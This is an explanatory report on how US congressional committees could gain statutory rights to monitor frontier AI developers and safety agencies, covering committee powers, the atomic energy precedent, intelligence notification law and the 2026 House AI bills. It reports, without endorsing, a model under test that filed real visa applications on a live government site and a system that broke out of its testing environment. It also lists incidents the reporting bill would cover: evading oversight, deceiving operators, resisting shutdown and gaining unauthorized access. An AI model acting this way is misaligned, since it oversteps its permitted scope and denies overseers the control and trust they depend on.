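# Statutory rights of legislative committees to monitor AI developers and AI safety agencies

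## What a statutory oversight mandate is

Legislative oversight is a legislature's review of how officials carry out its laws and how the bodies it governs behave. In the United States Congress, committees do most of this work, each covering a set of subjects. A statutory oversight mandate is a provision of law that gives a committee a lasting right to information or requires others to supply it. Congress has written such mandates for nuclear energy, intelligence and tax records. Its members are now arguing over how to oversee artificial intelligence, after the November 2026 elections gave Democrats majorities in both chambers from 3 January 2027.

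The argument concerns both frontier developers, which are the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, and safety agencies, which are the public bodies that test or supervise advanced AI. These agencies include the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in the US Department of Commerce, Britain's AI Security Institute, and the European Union's AI Office.

An episode from October 2026 illustrates how news of an AI incident currently travels. As Hoefer recounts in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (2026), the developer Anthropic disclosed that a model under test had filed 20 incomplete visa applications on a live State Department website in May and August. The model was supposed to fill in a practice copy of the form, but found the real one when the copy failed to load. Anthropic reported the matter to the government itself,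 a White House task force then told developers to disclose incidents immediately, and three federal agencies published voluntary incident practices for companies. Each of these steps was up to the company or the executive branch. A legislative committee could ask about the visa applications only once it knew about the incident, a condition that a statutory mandate can remove.

### Where a committee's authority comes from

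Most of a congressional committee's powers come from its own chamber's rules. These rules set its jurisdiction (the subjects it may handle) and let it hold hearings and issue subpoenas, which are legally binding orders to testify or hand over records. Jurisdiction over AI is spread across many committees. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that the Great American AI Act, a 269-page discussion draft from June 2026, would have gone to as many as eight House committees as a single bill, so its drafters split it up. Still, chamber rules give a new majority real power immediately, without the president's help. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) records Senator Ed Markey's election-night joke that someone would have to plant "new forests" for the Democrats' subpoenas. But to use a subpoena, a committee must already know enough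 to decide what testimony or records to demand.

A statute reaches further because it can put a standing duty on people outside Congress. It can require an agency head or a company to report to a committee named in the statute, without waiting for the committee to ask. The duty lasts until Congress repeals it or lets it expire. Enacting a statute requires passage by both chambers and then either the president's signature or a two-thirds vote in each chamber to override a veto. The law firm Crowell & Moring, in *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), expects divided government to leave the scope and timing of any AI law uncertain. A statute that names a committee also cannot easily stop a chamber from abolishing that committee, because the Constitution lets each chamber make its own rules.

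A chamber of Congress can use a one-off resolution, which needs no presidential signature, to authorize a particular investigation or set up a select committee on one subject. A joint committee has members from both chambers, and both must agree to create it. A House select committee normally expires with the two-year Congress that created it unless the next House renews it. A one-off resolution also does not oblige a company to volunteer information.

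A committee chair can also send a company a letter with questions, which the company may decline to answer. Many companies answer anyway, because a chair who gets no reply can follow up with a subpoena, which a member of the minority usually can't do. The AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, a voluntary group of more than two dozen House members, is similarly informal. Lau and colleagues report that it plans to act as a rapid-response body after AI failures, drawing on its members' contacts in industry, government and the intelligence agencies. Using these contacts may well be faster than relying on any statute, but the contacts can stop helping whenever they choose.

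### What a statute can grant

The rights that a statute can give a committee run, roughly, from weak to strong:

1. Periodic reports. An agency or company sends a report on a calendar date, usually once a year. The committee gets the sender's own summary.
2. Event notices. An incident or a decision triggers a report, due within a set time such as 48 hours or seven days.
3. Access to records. The committee can ask for the underlying documents and the holder has to supply them. Federal tax law works this way for the two chambers' tax committees, whose chairs can obtain tax returns from the Treasury by written request.
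4. Inspection. The committee's staff, or experts acting for it, can go in and look, without first having to know which document to ask for.
5. Consent. An act cannot take effect until the committee approves it.

The best-known American formula, the duty to keep a committee "fully and currently informed", spans the lower part of this ladder. Congress imposed it in 1946 for the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy and later extended it to the intelligence committees. It requires officials to tell the committee everything relevant as it happens. This is broader than an event notice because it does not depend on a list of triggers, but officials still decide what is relevant.

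In the United States, a committee cannot lawfully hold the strongest right, a veto over executive action. In *INS v. Chadha* (1983), the Supreme Court struck down a law that let one chamber veto an executive decision, holding that Congress can change people's legal rights only by passing a bill through both chambers and presenting it to the president. A committee veto is invalid for the same reason. Congress can instead require notice and a waiting period, as it does for large arms sales, so that members have time to pass a law blocking the action if they have the votes.

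The ranking is rough, because a detailed notice within two days may be more useful than a right to a million pages that no one on the staff has time to read. But it shows how modest the current proposals are. Two bills in the U.S. House of Representatives would give committees only reports and notices. The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which would set safety duties for frontier developers, gives the right to see a very large developer's unredacted records to an independent verification organization, a licensed outside body that assesses the company's risk controls. The *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026) gives the Department of Commerce the power to inspect company books and issue subpoenas.

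Even within those limits, a committee can monitor implementation, procedures or threats. To monitor implementation, the FRONTIER Act would have the Government Accountability Office, Congress's audit agency, report yearly to two named committees on whether there are enough licensed verification organizations and whether they are independent of the industry. The bill also covers procedures, since it would require Commerce to report changes in the methods it uses to judge whether a model poses an imminent catastrophic risk. For threats, the AI Incident Reporting Act would give Commerce 48 hours to inform congressional leaders and certain committee chairs of a report that presents an imminent or ongoing risk of serious harm.

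### Police patrols and fire alarms

In 1984 the political scientists Mathew McCubbins and Thomas Schwartz published *Congressional Oversight Overlooked*, a reply to colleagues who thought Congress neglected oversight. The paper distinguishes two kinds of oversight. In "police patrol" oversight, a committee inspects some of an agency's activity on its own initiative, looking for problems. In "fire alarm" oversight, Congress sets rules that let citizens and interest groups examine an agency's actions, complain about them and seek a remedy, and members step in when someone complains.

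McCubbins and Schwartz argued that legislators have good reason to prefer "fire-alarm" oversight, which responds to complaints, to "police-patrol" oversight, which routinely looks for problems. Patrols spend time on conduct that nobody objects to. Alarms leave the searching to people with a grievance, and the legislator who responds gets the credit. They concluded that legislators who seemed to neglect oversight had mostly chosen the method that took them less effort.

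Their argument assumes that someone outside can see the harm and has a reason to complain. That assumption is doubtful for frontier AI, because hardly anyone outside a developer can see a model misbehave in testing, whereas a trucking firm knows what a transport regulator has done to it. Representative Erin Houchin, a co-sponsor of the FRONTIER Act, made a related point in *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, 2026). She cited an AI system that had broken out of its developer's testing environment that week and said such an incident should not "stay behind closed doors".

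A law built on event notices relies on the developer to report incidents, and the developer has the most to lose from reporting them. The AI Incident Reporting Act is meant to correct for this. A developer that breaks the reporting rules would face a penalty of up to $2 million, with each day of a continuing violation counted as a separate offense. With narrow exceptions, nobody could use a report as evidence against the company that filed it. These incentives are reasonable, but they do nothing about incidents that the developer fails to notice.

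Employees and outside researchers could also raise the alarm, but so far they have little legal support. In June 2026, Steptoe's *Federal Artificial Intelligence Legislative Tracker* (2026) listed the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which would bar retaliation against people who report AI security vulnerabilities or violations, as only introduced. The FRONTIER Act would let members of the public report critical safety incidents to a new under secretary at Commerce. But the under secretary "shall" review what developers submit and only "may" review what the public submits. The bill's yearly incident report to Congress would cover only reviewed incidents, so Congress might never learn of an incident that an outsider reported.

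A committee that routinely checks an agency's work, known as "police-patrol" oversight, doesn't need an informant, but it does need access to information. The strength of its access rights therefore matters. If the committee relies on yearly reports, the agency decides what it sees.

### Companies and the agencies that watch them

A committee that oversees a developer checks whether the company is controlling the risks of its models. Its more traditional task is checking whether officials are doing their job, which is what it does when it oversees a safety agency.

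A committee can get information from a developer directly, through a hearing, a subpoena or a statute that requires the company to report to it. Both House bills use an indirect route, in which developers report to Commerce, which then informs Congress. This route has advantages because an agency can hire specialists, protect trade secrets and sort serious reports from trivial ones. But the committee sees only what the agency passes on, and an agency that missed a warning has a motive to pass on less.

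Members also already distrust the Commerce Department on AI matters. Lau and colleagues report that House Democrats opened a probe into whether Nvidia holdings associated with Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's family had influenced his decisions, amid criticism of the department's handling of Megaspeed, an Nvidia customer it had investigated for suspected chip smuggling. A department spokesman said it had followed proper procedure. Even if the probe finds nothing, it shows why a mandate that treats the agency only as a source of information about developers would leave out half of the subject, the agency's own conduct.

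Officials would also help decide which companies the law covers. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan defines a frontier developer as one that has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and notes that the under secretary could raise the threshold by regulation. The AI Incident Reporting Act leaves even the initial threshold to the Secretary of Commerce.

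### The law as of December 2026

No general federal law on frontier AI appears to exist, so no such law gives committees a right to information about it. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) still described an absence of comprehensive federal legislation on 2 December. The one enacted law in Steptoe's tracker, a selective list, concerns sexual images published without consent. *Rep. Moran Introduces AI Incident Reporting Act* (Office of Rep. Nathaniel Moran) stated that the country had had "no clear and formal mechanism" for learning of AI failures. As the bill's sponsor, Moran had reason to stress the gap, but nothing in the later record contradicts him. Older mandates cover part of the subject incidentally. For example, if an intelligence agency uses a frontier model, its duty to keep the intelligence committees informed extends to that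 use.

The annual defense authorization acts are the most likely place for an exception. Congress includes many reporting duties to the Armed Services committees in them, and a clause about AI that the Pentagon buys could be in the act for fiscal 2026 without appearing in a general tracker of AI bills. The act for fiscal 2027 was unfinished on 1 December, when the main AI dispute over it concerned chip exports to China. A defense clause might resemble a separate Senate bill. According to The Vanguard USA's *Senate bill S. 5601 targets Pentagon AI supplier security* (2026), the bill would require large AI contractors to report acute national security risks to the Pentagon, which would then have seven days to inform the Armed Services committees. Such a right would cover only developers with Pentagon contracts.

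Congress had not authorized CAISI as of June 2026, according to FedScoop's *Bipartisan ‘Great American AI Act’ draft proposes new federal AI governance framework*. The draft act would have written the center into law and authorized $100 million a year for fiscal 2027 to 2029. By 17 September, none of the bills carved out of the draft had reached the House floor, according to Saxena, so CAISI probably still exists only by decision of the Commerce Department. This is a weak foundation for oversight. Lutnick renamed the center, formerly the US AI Safety Institute, in 2025, and without a founding statute Congress has no obvious text in which to write the center's duties to a committee.

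The two House bills stand as follows.

Representatives Jay Obernolte (Republican) and Lori Trahan (Democrat) introduced the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) on 23 July 2026. In September, LegiScan's bill-tracking page, *FRONTIER Act* (2026), showed the bill pending before the Energy and Commerce Committee, with an additional referral to the Science Committee. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reported that Trahan released an outline of a revised version on 19 November, without the full text. Obernolte had not signed on to the changes by 1 December.

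Representative Moran, a Republican, introduced the AI Incident Reporting Act (H.R. 9477) on 25 June 2026, and the House referred it to the Energy and Commerce Committee. In July, LegiScan's *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026) listed no co-sponsors or amendments.

Both bills lapse on 3 January 2027 unless they become law first, and their sponsors would then have to reintroduce them in the new Congress.

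### Five questions to ask of any mandate

A right on paper can fail at several points between the event and the committee room. Five questions pick out where.

1. Does the committee hear in time? In the visa case the model acted in May and August, and the public learned of it in October.
2. Is what it hears complete? Someone decides what counts as an incident, and someone else may remove trade secrets or company names before the report goes out.
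3. Can the committee understand it? Part of the difficulty is a shortage of expert staff. Part of it is technical opacity, the difficulty of knowing what a model can or will do even with full access to it, and hiring does not cure that.
4. Can it check it? A committee needs some evidence that the sender did not write, such as raw records, an inspection or a witness with no stake in the answer.
5. Can it act on it? Under the FRONTIER Act the power to suspend a dangerous model would belong to the Secretary of Commerce, which would leave a committee with publicity, pressure on the budget and the slow business of passing another law.

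## Which committee holds the right

The answers to all five questions depend on which committee holds the right. A committee that writes an agency's governing law can threaten to change that law when officials stall, which a committee limited to holding hearings cannot do. A committee with security-cleared staff can accept a secret notice that one without such staff would have to refuse. Congress once gave nearly all of these advantages to one committee, the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, which existed from 1946 to 1977. The senators now asking for a single AI committee would copy only some of its features.

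### The Joint Committee on Atomic Energy

Congress created the joint committee in the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, alongside the Atomic Energy Commission, the civilian agency that ran the country's nuclear program. *9/11 Commission Recommendations*, a 2004 Congressional Research Service study, describes a dispute over jurisdiction that preceded the act. Senator Arthur Vandenberg proposed a joint committee in September 1945, a month after Hiroshima, and the Senate agreed without debate. The Truman administration's allies in the House preferred to leave the subject with the existing committees, so the House did not act on the proposal. The Senate then set up a temporary committee, which drafted the bill that became the act.

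The joint committee had nine members from each chamber, and no more than five of each nine could come from one party. Congressional leaders chose senior legislators and made sure some also sat on the armed services and foreign relations committees. A seat did not count toward the Senate's limits on committee assignments, so senators could join without giving up another committee, and members tended to stay.

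Much of the committee's power came from its control over legislation. Every bill that dealt mainly with atomic energy went to it, and no other permanent joint committee in modern times has had authority to report bills to the floor. When the two chambers passed different versions of a bill, the committee's members negotiated the compromise. From 1963, the commission needed a yearly bill from the committee to authorize everything it did, so an official who withheld information from the committee was offending the people who would write the next year's bill.

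The duty to keep the committee "fully and currently informed" at first applied only to the commission. In 1954 Congress extended the duty to the Defense Department's nuclear work and required every other agency to supply any information the committee requested about its own nuclear work. A 1975 memorandum by the research service argued that the commission might have ignored the same words in an ordinary resolution, because the resolution would have lacked the force of law.

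The Joint Committee on Atomic Energy could see restricted data that other committees could not. Senator Stuart Symington had served on the Armed Services Committee for 18 years, but he learned how many atomic weapons the military had and where it kept them only after he joined the joint committee in 1971.

The joint committee had enough staff to use the information it received. It averaged about 20 employees, when the law generally limited other committees to four professionals and six clerks, and it could also borrow the commission's own experts. From 1951, the commission had to submit certain decisions to the committee 30 days before acting on them, starting with exchanges of restricted data with other countries. This gave members time to object while officials could still change course. Such a waiting period would be lawful even after *Chadha*.

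These powers were not enough on their own. The legal scholars Harold Green and Allen Rosenthal, whose 1961 study the Congressional Research Service relies on, found the committee fairly passive until late 1949, even though it already had the statutory powers that later made it feared. In the 1950s Lewis Strauss, the commission's chairman, withheld some information despite the duty to inform the committee, on the ground that he also advised President Eisenhower in confidence. Strauss left in 1958, and the committee's senators agreed to confirm his successor, John McCone, only after he assured them that he shared their view of how to run the commission. The right to information survived a determined official's resistance because the committee also had a say in who replaced him.

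### Promotion and abolition

Observers credited the joint committee with the decision to build the hydrogen bomb, the survival of the first nuclear submarine against Navy resistance, and almost all of the civilian nuclear power program. The list consists of things the committee got built and includes no danger that it caught.

Green and Rosenthal thought the committee's essence was its "positive sense of mission". Its members believed in nuclear energy and pushed a cautious commission to expand. In the early years they also defended the commission against critics in the House Appropriations Committee. After joining the committee, Symington was shocked by how much Admiral Hyman Rickover influenced it when promoting his nuclear submarines and ships. Few other members of Congress knew much about nuclear energy, and Congress almost always followed the committee when it was united.

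That arrangement weakened as commercial reactors spread and safety groups objected that the commission was both promoting and regulating them. In 1974 Congress replaced the commission with a regulator and a research agency, and the House gave another committee some oversight of civilian nuclear energy. Common Cause, an advocacy group, called the joint committee a "huckster for the nuclear power industry" in 1976. The House's Democratic majority stripped the joint committee of power in January 1977, and both chambers abolished it that August.

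The joint committee shows that Congress can create a body that officials do not dare to ignore. But the committee was slow to worry about reactor safety even though it had the best information, and much of the pressure to address the problem came from people with far less access. Outsiders cannot see an unreleased AI model the way those people could see the reactors.

### The 9/11 Commission's attempt to copy it

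In July 2004 the 9/11 Commission, the independent panel that investigated the September 2001 attacks, called congressional oversight of intelligence "dysfunctional". It urged Congress to create a joint intelligence committee modeled on the atomic energy committee, or to give one committee in each chamber the power to both authorize and fund intelligence programs. Senators John McCain and Joseph Lieberman introduced a bill that would have forbidden Congress to adjourn until each chamber had changed its rules to adopt one of these options.

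Congress refused to create a joint intelligence committee. A Senate resolution of 9 October 2004 rearranged some committee powers without creating one, and neither chamber's version of that year's intelligence reform bill included one. Aides objected to the idea in Roll Call's *Panel That Folded in 1977 Is Suddenly Hot Again*. One senior Republican aide in the Senate said that nobody wants to serve on a joint committee and that a joint intelligence panel would "weaken oversight". The objection was reasonable for the joint committees that survived, which by then played almost no part in writing laws, but weaker for the atomic energy committee, which had controlled legislation.

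The Congressional Research Service doubted for other reasons that anyone could re-create the original committee. Other members of Congress had mostly deferred to it because they had little interest in atomic energy, and the same party controlled both chambers throughout its 30 years. The intelligence committees already had the "fully and currently informed" formula, yet the 9/11 Commission still found their oversight inadequate, so the formula was evidently less effective without other powers to support it.

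In 1946 the government kept nuclear technology and its secrets under tight control, so a duty placed on one agency covered most of the important information. Today private developers hold most of the facts about frontier models, so the same duty on the Commerce Department would cover much less. AI also came up in an estimated 40 percent of the 2026 congressional races, according to Bolden in *50+ Advocacy Groups Urge Schumer And Jeffries To Freeze Big Tech Allies*, so members of Congress are unlikely to defer to a small group of colleagues on it.

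### The proposals of 2026

Senator Ruben Gallego asked the Senate's leaders on 9 September 2026 for a bipartisan select committee on AI, starting with the next Congress. Senator Ben Ray Luján also called for a select committee in a letter on 24 September (Keith 2026, *Luján Calls for Bipartisan Senate Select Committee on AI*). Luján argued that AI "does not fit neatly within a single policy lane" and that task forces and caucuses cannot replace a lasting institution with its own expertise. His committee would hold hearings, coordinate work across the Senate and recommend policy, and would "complement, not displace" the existing committees. He did not specify the committee's membership or jurisdiction in the letter.

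In November the idea became part of the contest for Senate majority leader. Senator John Hickenlooper, who had not yet endorsed a candidate, proposed a select committee in letters to both contenders, Chuck Schumer and Chris Van Hollen. Van Hollen answered, "I do think we need a joint committee" (Associated Press, carried by WFTV). His fuller plan would also strengthen the existing committees and revive the Office of Technology Assessment, Congress's former technical advisory agency (Giella, 2026, *Chris Van Hollen unveils AI plan*). He said a joint committee was needed because AI touches every standing committee in the Senate.

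The same fact explains the resistance to a select panel, since each of those committees has a chair who could lose jurisdiction. Senator Ted Cruz, the Republican who chairs the Commerce Committee, told the Associated Press that taking AI away from his committee and others "makes no sense". Ron Wyden, the incoming Finance chairman, wanted to see the specifics, and Bernie Sanders, who expects to chair the health and labor committee, did not immediately endorse the idea. In the House, Hakeem Jeffries, the incoming speaker, declined in October to rule out a select panel. Lau and colleagues cite a November report by the news site Semafor that some incoming committee leaders were lobbying against one to protect their jurisdictions.

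Senate Democrats re-elected Schumer on 1 December. He had not said whether he supported a new committee, but his spokeswoman had told the Associated Press that he was working closely with the incoming committee heads on an AI agenda. That sounds more like a plan to use the existing committees than to bypass them, though it doesn't commit him to either.

The chairs are protecting their jurisdiction, but they also have a case, because their committees can already write laws and some are preparing for AI work. The National Law Review's *Business Planning Regarding the Coming Congressional Investigations in 2027* reports that Maggie Hassan, the expected chair of the Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee, had advertised for an adviser on AI security and safety. New bodies also have a poor record on AI. *Congress Is Suddenly Waking Up to the AI Doomsday Threat*, a *Wall Street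 Journal* article carried in the Hindustan Times, notes that earlier working groups and new committees produced little beyond basic proposals and road maps.

Luján's promise not to displace anyone may be necessary to get a committee at all. But it is a major concession, because it gives up the exclusive control over bills that gave the atomic energy committee much of its power. A select committee can still investigate without that control. The House's select committee on China has no authority to report bills, yet it helped obtain a long sworn interview with the head of Nvidia in December. But if a witness declines to answer a question, it can't use next year's authorization bill to require the answer.

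### One draft, eight committees

Representatives Obernolte and Trahan split up the draft Great American AI Act because no single House committee was responsible for AI, and the bill would have gone to as many as eight. It covered research funding, cybersecurity, school curricula, teacher training, workforce programs and safety rules for the largest models. Each committee could have claimed time to examine its portion before the bill reached the floor.

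Saxena explains that most of the package was split into 11 bills, each of which went to the committee responsible for its subject. The House Science Committee approved its bills in July. The safety rules became the FRONTIER Act, and in September Obernolte was still hoping to get it a first hearing at Energy and Commerce. He called the process "frustratingly slow" and wanted to recombine the bills for a floor vote in December.

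Splitting a bill also divides its monitoring rights among committees. Reports required by a statute usually go to the committees that handled the bill, so the members who learn about federal AI research may not be the ones who learn about safety incidents. Expertise does not determine who gets a bill. Obernolte, a computer engineer with a graduate degree in AI, chairs the House's AI task force, but the Miami Herald reported that Steve Scalise, the House Republican leader, would look to Energy and Commerce and its chairman, Brett Guthrie, for AI legislation rather than to Obernolte.

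### The Nvidia interviews

On 30 November 2026 Rick Crawford, the Republican chairman of the House Intelligence Committee, withdrew his committee from an interview with Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, scheduled for the next day. Huang had admitted to an affair with a former executive of Megaspeed, the Nvidia customer under investigation for chip smuggling. American officials suspected her of working for Chinese intelligence. China denies the allegation, and Megaspeed denies wrongdoing.

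The Daily Beast's *Republicans Accused of Plot to Bury Sex-Mad CEO Spy Scandal* reports that Crawford signed the letter that demanded Huang's appearance and said his committee would take part. His office later described a "divide and conquer oversight effort" in which two other committees would use the limited time for unclassified questions and House Intelligence would pursue the classified ones separately. Crawford also worried that members might hint at secrets in an unclassified setting.

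The explanation is plausible, since a question from someone who has read the intelligence can reveal its contents. It did not satisfy everyone in his party. Drozdiak and Birnbaum, in *Nvidia CEO Huang to avoid intelligence panel scrutiny in Congress hearing*, quote Ann Wagner, a Republican on the intelligence committee, calling the committee's absence "disgraceful", though she understood that a classified hearing would follow. Jim Himes, the committee's senior Democrat, could not reverse the decision, but he said in a statement that the committee's regular briefings left its members "uniquely positioned" to ask how Nvidia's best chips had reached China.

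The chairs and senior Democrats of the Foreign Affairs and China committees, four people in all, questioned Huang. The House Select Committee on the CCP's *Chairmen Moolenaar and Mast Release Complete Transcript of Jensen Huang Transcribed Interview* (2026) confirms that he answered under oath. KPBS's *Nvidia's Huang said 'I do not recall' 138 times when questioned* (2026) reports that the session lasted nearly 12 hours. Huang testified that the government had never given him a counterintelligence debriefing about the relationship. Members who receive regular briefings from the spy agencies might have known which follow-up questions to ask.

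They might also have known less than Himes implied. The day before Crawford's decision, he told CNN that even the "gang of eight", the congressional leaders who have the strongest information rights and receive the most sensitive briefings, had "no idea" what ties the woman had to China's security ministry. If Himes was right, the agencies had either not found the answer or not shared it. His absence from the interview would then matter less than it seemed to, and less than this earlier failure.

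By 4 December, ABP Live's *'I Made 1st Move On Alice'* had reported that House Intelligence would itself question Huang the following week. The episode shows a delay and a change of setting, and it would be unfair to call it a cover-up on this evidence. Still, one majority member decided when his committee would use what it knew, on the eve of the interview and over the objections of members from both parties. A statute that gives "the committee" a right to question an AI developer would leave the same decision to its chair.

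The Senate Banking Committee limited the damage by having Huang testify in public on 3 December. KPBS notes that this hearing produced information similar to what he had said in private. If one committee had held exclusive authority over Nvidia, as the atomic energy committee did over reactors, its chairman's decision would have been harder to work around.

### Capture by industry

Political scientists call it capture when an overseer comes to serve the interests of those it oversees. The atomic energy committee's members were captured mostly through their own convictions. A committee overseeing AI could also be captured through campaign money, because the industry is spending heavily on elections.

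The House Democratic Commission on AI and the Innovation Economy, a party body with no legal powers, is the closest thing the next House majority has to a single AI panel. Jeffries launched it in December 2025 to develop expertise "in partnership with the innovation community", according to the Office of Rep. Zoe Lofgren's *Leader Jeffries Announces New House Democratic Commission* (2025). Sludge's *The Democrats New AI Panel Is Led by Big Tech Allies* (2025) criticized its leaders' ties to technology companies.

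The news outlet The Lever later reviewed campaign records and found unusually large support for the five leaders from AI-linked political groups, executives and investors (*Democrats Backed by Industry Super PACs Are Writing the Party’s AI Plan*, Truthout). One such group, Leading the Future, had endorsed Josh Gottheimer, a co-chair, and spent more than $8 million to defeat Alex Bores, who wrote New York's AI safety law, in a congressional primary. The technology investor Ron Conway, one of the group's main backers, and his wife had given $44,000 to Lofgren's fundraising committee and $14,000 directly to her campaign.

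These sums are evidence of access and perhaps sympathy, but not of changed votes, since a politician who already favors an industry will attract its money without being bought. After the Bores race, legislators on the other side of the argument also know what they may face for backing a safety bill.

Spreading the work among many committees would only partly guard against industry influence, because two leaders of the commission also hold or seek top posts on the regular committees. Lofgren is seeking to chair the House Science Committee, and Frank Pallone is the top Democrat on Energy and Commerce, which has the FRONTIER Act before it. The more than 50 advocacy groups whose letter Bolden describes were worried about the regular committees, and asked Schumer and Jeffries to give chairs only to members who refuse money from the industry's political groups. Still, an industry that wants little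 oversight would find one committee easier to win over than eight, and the choice of chair would matter far more if there were only one.

### Several committees, and rights for the minority

A single committee can build more expertise, because it can afford several technical specialists where eight committees might each hire one. A developer that shares a dangerous finding with only one staff also runs less risk of a leak. However, several committees are better at catching one another's failures. The atomic energy committee had expertise and few rivals, and other legislators took decades to challenge its assumptions.

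A statute could combine the two by giving one expert committee in each chamber the main right to information and sending the same notices to a second committee with different loyalties, such as one that handles homeland security or government operations. This would reduce secrecy somewhat, but it would also make it harder for one chair to suppress a warning, because a rival could ask why nothing had happened. Luján's select committee could serve as the expert committee if the Senate gave it a staff and a lasting right to records. Without a role in writing legislation, though, it would depend on other committees to act on what it found.

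Giving the right to more committees doesn't help if the majority party is reluctant to use it, because the same party chairs every committee in a chamber. According to the National Law Review's *Congressional Oversight Following the Midterm Elections*, the chair of the House oversight committee only has to consult the senior minority member before issuing a subpoena, and this consultation "imposes little meaningful limitation". Minority members have much less power. The main exception is the seven-member rule, a law that lets seven members of that committee request information from federal agencies.

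The atomic energy committee is a precedent for stronger protection of the minority party. No more than five of the nine members from each chamber could belong to the same party, which kept the two sides nearly even however large the majority in the chamber. Senior members of both parties also had to confirm its professional staff. An AI statute could go further by requiring that the senior minority member receive every notice at the same time as the chair and have the same right to request the underlying records.

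A right for the minority to compel testimony is harder to defend. A party out of power could use it to harass a company or an administration before an election, and a developer might face two sets of demands about the same incident. Crawford's concern about secrets would also apply. A right to receive notices carries much less of that risk, since a senior minority member can keep a secret as well as a chair with the same clearance. Himes would still have missed the interview if he had only a right to notice, but a minority member who has the facts can make a more specific objection than that he was excluded.

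The majority will write the House's rules in January, and majorities seldom give away power over their own investigations. A statute is more likely to give the minority some of that power. President Trump can veto any AI law, so Democrats will probably need Republican support to pass one, and Republicans will be negotiating as the minority in both chambers.

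## Duties to notify committees of incidents and threats

What the members named in an AI statute learn about an incident will depend on how Congress drafts the notice requirement. A drafter has to decide what triggers the duty, when notice is due, who sends it, who receives it, what it must contain, and what anyone may do with the information afterward. Congress has the most experience with these choices in intelligence oversight, where two presidents withheld information from most of their overseers while claiming to follow the law.

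### The intelligence model

Federal law sets out the duty in 50 U.S.C. 3091 to 3093. Section 3091 requires the president to keep the congressional intelligence committees "fully and currently informed" of intelligence activities, including significant ones that are still only planned. The president must also promptly report illegal intelligence activity and any corrective action.

Section 3092 gives the heads of agencies a similar duty for everything except covert action. They must report significant intelligence failures in writing, explain why each one matters, and hand over material that the committees request, all with "due regard" for protecting sensitive sources and methods. Even with that qualification, agencies must report their own failures. Neither of the House AI bills would require the same of the Commerce Department, so it could mislay a warning about a model without having to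 tell Congress.

Section 3093 covers covert action, meaning operations intended to influence events abroad without the American role becoming apparent. The president must approve each operation in a written finding and normally report it to both intelligence committees before it starts. In extraordinary circumstances the president may tell only eight leaders: the Speaker, the House minority leader, the Senate's majority and minority leaders, and the chair and senior minority member of each committee. The president may also put off telling anyone, but must then inform the committees "in a timely fashion" and explain the delay.

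President Reagan relied on an earlier version of that last provision. On 17 January 1986 he signed a finding that authorized arms sales to Iran, which his administration hoped would help free American hostages in Lebanon. In the finding, he directed the director of central intelligence not to report it to Congress until he said otherwise. A Lebanese magazine exposed the dealings on 3 November, 290 days later. The following month the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel argued that the words "timely fashion" gave the president "virtually unfettered discretion" over when to tell the committees.

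In 1988 the Senate voted to require presidents to notify committees of covert actions within 48 hours, but the proposal did not become law. When Congress rewrote the statute in 1991, it kept the vaguer requirement of notice in a "timely fashion", but gave presidents a firm deadline of 48 hours to put an oral approval of a covert action in writing. Both rules still apply.

After the attacks of September 2001, notice came much faster but still accomplished little. On 4 October 2001, President Bush authorized the National Security Agency to intercept some communications of people in the United States without a warrant. Officials began briefing the leaders of the intelligence committees on 25 October, but did not brief most other members for more than four years. Senator Jay Rockefeller, the senior Democrat on the Senate committee, attended a briefing on 17 July 2003 and sent Vice President Cheney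 a handwritten letter the same day. He wrote that he was neither a technician nor a lawyer and, because he could not consult staff or counsel, felt unable to evaluate the program fully, much less endorse it.

The *New York Times* revealed the program in December 2005. Jane Harman, the senior Democrat on the House committee, at first defended it as essential. Within weeks she wrote to the president that the law required him to brief the full committees. The Congressional Research Service reached a similar view in January 2006, because the procedure for briefing only eight leaders covers covert action and the program was intelligence collection. The administration maintained that it had kept Congress properly informed.

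Rockefeller needed a lawyer, an engineer and permission to talk to his colleagues, and a shorter deadline would not have given him these. In 2010 Congress addressed part of this problem for covert action. When a president restricts access to a finding to the eight leaders, all other members of the intelligence committees must now be told that it exists and given a general description. After 180 days the president must give them all access to the finding or explain in writing why not.

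### The AI Incident Reporting Act, clause by clause

Representative Moran's AI Incident Reporting Act has firmer deadlines than the intelligence law. A developer would have to report a model's attempts to evade human oversight, deceive its operators, resist shutdown or gain unauthorized access to systems. It would also have to report stolen model weights (the numerical values that make up a trained model) and capabilities that could seriously help someone carry out cyberattacks or build weapons of mass destruction. The Commerce Department could add other reportable events by rule.

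Some of the triggers are narrow. One covers AI systems that can speed up or automate AI research, but only if a model has shown this ability "when unprompted". A developer that had assigned the research to its model could argue that it had nothing to report. Another covers near misses, but only if luck, or something else unrelated to the developer's own controls, prevented the harm. Companies therefore don't have to report every attempt they block, but neither Commerce nor Congress would learn how often a company's last safeguard was all that prevented harm.

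All of the duties concern models that the Secretary of Commerce designates as "covered" in regulations due within 180 days of enactment. If the regulations listed models by name, a developer would not have to report an incident with an unreleased model that Commerce did not know about. Regulations that covered every model above a threshold, released or not, would avoid this problem.

A developer would have seven days to report to Commerce from the time it "knows, or reasonably believes" that reportable activity has occurred. "Reasonably believes" is a useful phrase because a company could not wait for certainty before reporting. The bill would also require Commerce to set a shorter deadline, of the department's choosing, when there is an imminent or ongoing risk of serious harm.

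The Commerce Department would have 48 hours after receiving a developer's report to tell Congress about an imminent or ongoing risk of serious harm. The bill doesn't specify who decides whether a risk is imminent, so in practice the department would. An official who underestimated a danger could therefore also delay Congress's chance to question that judgment.

The clause on less urgent reports has a more basic problem. It would give Commerce 30 days to inform Congress of "any report submitted under paragraph (2)", but paragraph (2) of the same subsection, (c), deals with supplemental reports, which developers file as new information emerges. Read literally, the clause would require Commerce to tell Congress about an update to a non-urgent report but not about the report itself. If the developer had nothing to add, Congress might never hear of the incident.

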